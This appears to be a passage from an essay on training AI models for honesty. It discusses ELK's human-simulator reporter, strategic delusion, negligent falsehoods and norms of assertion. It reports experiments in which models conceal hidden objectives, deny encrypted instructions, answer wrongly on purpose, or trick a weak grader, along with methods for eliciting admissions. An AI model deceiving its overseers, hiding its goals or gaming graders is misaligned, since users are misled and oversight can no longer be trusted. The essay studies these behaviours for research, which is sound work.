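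Their reason for this definition is practical. Someone with access only to the model could in principle detect a lie, but detecting a misconception takes someone who knows better than the model. There may be no such person for questions where the model knows more than any human.

The third advantage of the confidence target is that it doesn't reward a model for agreeing with a mistaken grader. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why such a reward is dangerous. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI has a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering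 somewhere in its internal state.

The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

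The direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people judge correctly. When the video would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Even with perfect labels, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

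The same thing can happen with the answer key behind a correctness target. Suppose a grader falsely remembers a seahorse emoji and marks "yes" as the right answer to whether one exists. A model that knows there isn't one loses λ points for saying so, gets 0 for "I don't know" and earns 1 for "yes". A confidence target doesn't push the model to change its "no". Developers can find and correct most such mistakes in trivia, but on harder questions graders will be wrong more often and less likely to notice.

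Still, the confidence target only avoids adding this pressure. It does not correct a model that is already a human simulator, meaning one that reports what people would conclude. Such a model can give the same answer in every sample, with a high token probability, and confidence labels would then train it to keep that answer. Agreement among samples does not show whether the answers come from what the model represents internally.

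This gap is also hard to close by testing how the answers behave. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example in response to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers vary as the reward requires but don't reveal what the predictor represents.

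### Why honesty alone is hard to enforce

Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness because an outsider could enforce it by checking claims about the world, without access to the system. Enforcing honesty requires knowing what the system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie could build one that nobody can interpret, perhaps one to which the idea of belief hardly applies. Training could produce such a system without anyone intending it, if lying earned more reward and the system's opacity hid the lies.

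They also worry about systems with many parts. A company's spokesperson may sincerely tell the public something that her colleagues know to be false. Most people would say that the company lied, though she did not. If a network of AI systems does the same, perhaps no single part stated something it didn't believe, so no part would have broken a rule of honesty.

Evans and colleagues' most important objection is that a system can satisfy a rule of honesty by changing its beliefs. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement, which they call *strategic delusion*. A developer could also cause this on purpose, by giving a system false beliefs that mislead its users but rarely interfere with its own work. If beliefs were easy to modify, a system might even change them for a single conversation.

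This objection applies directly to the confidence target, whose labels follow whatever the model favours. If a developer trained a model on false advertising and then on its own confidence, the model would sincerely repeat the advertising. An and Xu's experiment produced a milder version of this problem. Rewarding only the match between answers and reported confidence can change the answers as easily as the reports, and their model apparently earned its reward by giving wrong answers that it could correctly call unsure.

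But truthfulness doesn't avoid the problem of belief entirely, because "I don't know" is a statement about the system that makes it. Evans and colleagues call such statements *self-regarding* and accept that, without reliable tools for looking inside a system, evaluators can judge them only by indirect evidence, such as whether the system acts as though it didn't know. That evidence will often be too weak. An outsider can't check "I don't know" against the records the way they can check "1931", and a false "I don't know" is the main dishonesty that correctness training risks.

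Evans and colleagues argue only that honesty would not be enough by itself. They think a certificate of honesty, based on inspecting a system and how its developer trained it, could be an important part of a wider standard of truthfulness.

### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard that is stricter than sincerity but doesn't require perfect truth. Under this standard, AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this.

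Evaluators would first decide how likely the statement is to be false, using everything they know, including facts that came to light later. Then they would decide whether a system could have recognised the problem with the information available to it. They would base this second judgement on what AI systems in general can do at the time, not on the abilities of the particular system, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one.

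One way to judge negligence is to put other systems in the same situation. Suppose a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar systems would say something clearly more truthful, which includes saying "I don't know". Another way is to have the evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold.

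The standard treats the same misconception differently at different times. While GPT-5, Claude and other models all claimed that a seahorse emoji exists, comparing them would have cleared each one of negligence. Once most models get the question right, claiming that the emoji exists becomes negligent, even for a model whose internal state has not changed and which is just as sincere as before. Evans and colleagues recognise that comparing models can excuse a shared mistake, and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

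Most misconceptions would probably not be excused as the seahorse was. Tan and colleagues found that two models seldom make the same consistent error, so a group of different models would often disagree about such an answer, which would show that it was doubtful. The standard would therefore blame a developer for many errors that its own model could not detect.

A lucky guess usually meets the standard. If a model gives 1931 for the bridge without hedging, with an agreement of 0.3, and the evaluators know that 1931 is right, there is no falsehood to penalize. If nobody yet knows the year and the evidence makes 1931 only 30% likely, the same answer breaks the standard because it suggests far more confidence than the evidence supports. Evans and colleagues add that evaluators could reverse a penalty if the statement later turned out to be true.

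An accuracy standard still discourages habitual guessing. If a model states all its guesses as fact and three in ten are right, only the seven wrong answers count against it under this standard, while all ten would violate a standard of honesty. A hedged answer such as "Possibly 1931" does well under both. Evans and colleagues say that a system can decline to answer or note its uncertainty, and that noting it makes any falsehood much less severe.

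A developer can use different standards for training and accountability. Holding a company responsible for negligent falsehoods makes sense, because the company can add a second model, a document search or a filter to catch what the first model can't. Turning each of those falsehoods into a training example that ends in "I don't know" makes much less sense, because the model would learn to deny a belief it still holds.

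### Belief, truth and knowledge as rules for assertion

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what people may assert. The traditional account, which *Knowledge, Belief, and Assertion* traces to Paul Grice and John Searle, is that to assert something is to express a belief. This suggests a belief rule, under which people should assert only what they believe. Timothy Williamson contrasts the truth rule, "assert p only if p is true", with the knowledge rule, "assert p only if one knows p", and defends the knowledge rule.

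The table shows how each rule applies to a misconception and a lucky guess, assuming that the model believes its misconception, doesn't believe its guess, and can tell when it is guessing.

| Statement | Belief rule | Truth rule | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", stating the misconception | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| "I don't know", in place of the misconception | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
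| "1931", stating the lucky guess | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| "I don't know", in place of the lucky guess | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The belief rule matches the confidence target in both cases. The truth rule matches the correctness target for the misconception, but for the lucky guess it allows either response, while the correctness target requires the model to answer.

The knowledge rule is stricter than both targets. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, it would let the model answer only the 500 on which it is both confident and right. It also has an odd result for misconceptions. There is no seahorse emoji, so a model that is sure there is one doesn't know that there is, and the rule forbids it to say so. But the model also doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge, so the rule forbids it to say "I don't know" too. It can only stay silent or say something weaker that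 it does know, such as that it sometimes gets emoji wrong.

An assertion can break the knowledge rule and still be reasonable. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017), Williamson uses "warranted" only to mean that an assertion complies with this rule, so a speaker can have excellent evidence for an unwarranted assertion. This describes many misconceptions well. The model should not have said "yes", but that answer was reasonable given what it had learned.

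Lucky guesses are the difficult case for the truth rule, because it allows them. In *Must we know what we say?* (2005), Matthew Weiner defends the truth rule against the knowledge rule, arguing that it explains our judgements when combined with the general norms of conversation. Rewards for correct answers need a similar addition, the penalty for wrong answers, because they would otherwise favour guessing.

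According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some philosophers think a speaker needs knowledge in some contexts but only justified belief in others. This fits the case for letting a model's confidence cut-off for answering differ between a pub quiz and a drug dose. Other philosophers extend the knowledge rule from speech to belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. If people should believe only what they know, a misconception is a fault even when no one states it, and the remedy is to correct the belief.

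### Whether honesty about facts carries over

Alignment researchers would gain little from either target if it made models honest only about factual questions. They hope that a model that learns to report its doubts about trivia will also be honest about its goals and mistakes. The experiments below tested a related habit, admitting that something is wrong, but none trained a model to abstain.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) describe a method they call *self-report fine-tuning*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model answers correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The researchers trained the model on both its answer and its later reply, so it learned to give false answers half the time and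 then admit them.

The test was very different from the training. The model worked on a long task while following an instruction it had been told to keep secret, such as to book only flights on one expensive airline or to get a student to hand over an email address. When Li and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 directly whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one. After the training, it nearly always admitted its objective, and it wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, compared with none before the training.

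The trained model may reveal its objective more often partly because it is less likely to obey system instructions. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%, and the order to keep the objective secret was also a system instruction. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

Another of their experiments comes close to comparing the two targets directly. They took expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. By the measure of agreement, these are misconceptions. They then trained the model to judge its answers in one of two ways:

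| Answer in the conversation | Judgement matched to the truth | Judgement matched to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which the model rejects | "true" | "false" |
| The model's usual wrong answer | "false" | "true" |

Training the model on judgements that matched the truth mostly failed to make it more honest about hidden objectives, while training it on judgements that matched its belief restored much, but not all, of the effect. A correctness target trains a model to make reports that match the truth, and a confidence target trains it to make reports that match its belief. The result is therefore evidence that only reports that match a model's belief teach it to be honest more broadly. However, it comes from one model, and judging an answer is not the same as declining to give one.

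The training also seems to work only when there is some dishonesty to correct. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation, it revealed no details of its objectives. They suggest that training on false answers gives the training on admissions something to correct, since training the model only to give false answers lowered the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%.

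That recipe has an obvious cost, because it teaches a model to say false things. In a follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid this by using errors that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in a multiple-choice exam and kept the questions that the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training used wrong answers that the model never chose, and the other used its own wrong answers. (The earlier paper calls its trained-in errors "on-policy", and the follow-up calls the same recipe "off-policy", so the labels can mislead.)

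| Measure | Invented errors | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 48% | 11% |
| Admissions of wrong answers, minus false admissions, under orders to conceal | 48 points | 5 points |

Training on invented errors improved honesty far more than training on the model's own errors, but it also reduced accuracy far more. When told to conceal, the model trained on its own errors did no better than the untrained one. A model trained with the original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* gave 43% wrong answers in the same test, although Li and colleagues had found no significant loss of accuracy on three difficult benchmarks. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the recipe is suitable only for a separate copy of a model, used to help audit the original.

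It is less clear how much harm the model's own errors did. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another. One would expect zero, because the questions were chosen from those the model got right, and the 9% may come from asking them again. Training raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points measured from the first figure, but only 2 from the second.

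Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether transfer was weak because the model believed its own errors, which would make admitting them insincere. They compared two sets of the model's own errors, with average beliefs of 0.13 and 0.65. The two sets gave almost identical results, both far below those for invented errors. This is some evidence against the view that transfer depends on a match with belief, since admitting an error the model only weakly believed should match well enough. However, the test was small and used a single evaluation. The 0.65 figure is also puzzling, because if the model gets a question right at least 40% of the time, no wrong answer can make up more than 60% of its samples. The test must have used other questions or another measure of belief.

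The follow-up's results all come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single random seed, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that model's activations. If the results generalize, they are discouraging for both kinds of abstention training, because both use training examples built from answers the model already gives.

Training against actual lies has worked better. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues set up five situations in which Claude models are dishonest. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. In another, a model follows an encrypted instruction and denies that the instruction exists. They used training examples from unrelated situations, each pairing a prompt that encouraged deception with an honest reply in which the model confessed to having harmful instructions or to an earlier lie.

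This raised the average honesty rate in the five situations from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary data had a much smaller effect, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing a fragile habit of lying. It also could not have come from learning the right answers, because the training data contained none. The results were weakest for a model with a hidden goal, which was honest about that goal 36% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 10% with honesty prompts alone.

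*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes a different approach, tried at OpenAI. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it did anything wrong, and a second model rewards the report for accuracy. In one experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words. As its answers became more deceptive, its confessions became more reliable, until it admitted nearly every case.

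The evaluations covered hallucinations as well as cheating of this kind. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and the training improved this modestly. Joglekar and colleagues found that the trained model failed to confess when it was confused or the case was ambiguous, and they found no deliberate omissions. This suggests that confession can reveal only some hallucinations. A model can confess to a guess by reporting its low confidence, but it can't confess to a misconception, because it believes its answer was right. Confession therefore misses misconceptions, as the confidence target does, and rewarding the report for accuracy doesn't fix this unless the model has some other clue to the error.

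### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents combine properties that the two targets separate. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is the belief rule. It should also express calibrated uncertainty, which depends on the facts. A single misconception violates neither standard, but a model that is often confidently wrong violates the second.

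The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Judged by outcome alone, a lucky guess stated as fact is as good as knowledge, and a confidently stated misconception is as bad as a reckless guess that turns out wrong.

A model can't observe the outcome before it answers, so in practice it has to use its confidence to follow the ranking. The Model Spec doesn't assign values to the outcomes, but suppose they are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating it without hedging scores 2p − 1 on average, and hedging scores 1.3p − 0.5. The model should then answer without hedging when p is above 71%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and decline below 38%.

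In the invented test, the model would state the 600 confident answers without hedging, including the 100 misconceptions, and decline to give the 400 unsure ones. This behavior matches the confidence target exactly, although the ranking that produces it is based only on whether the answer is right.
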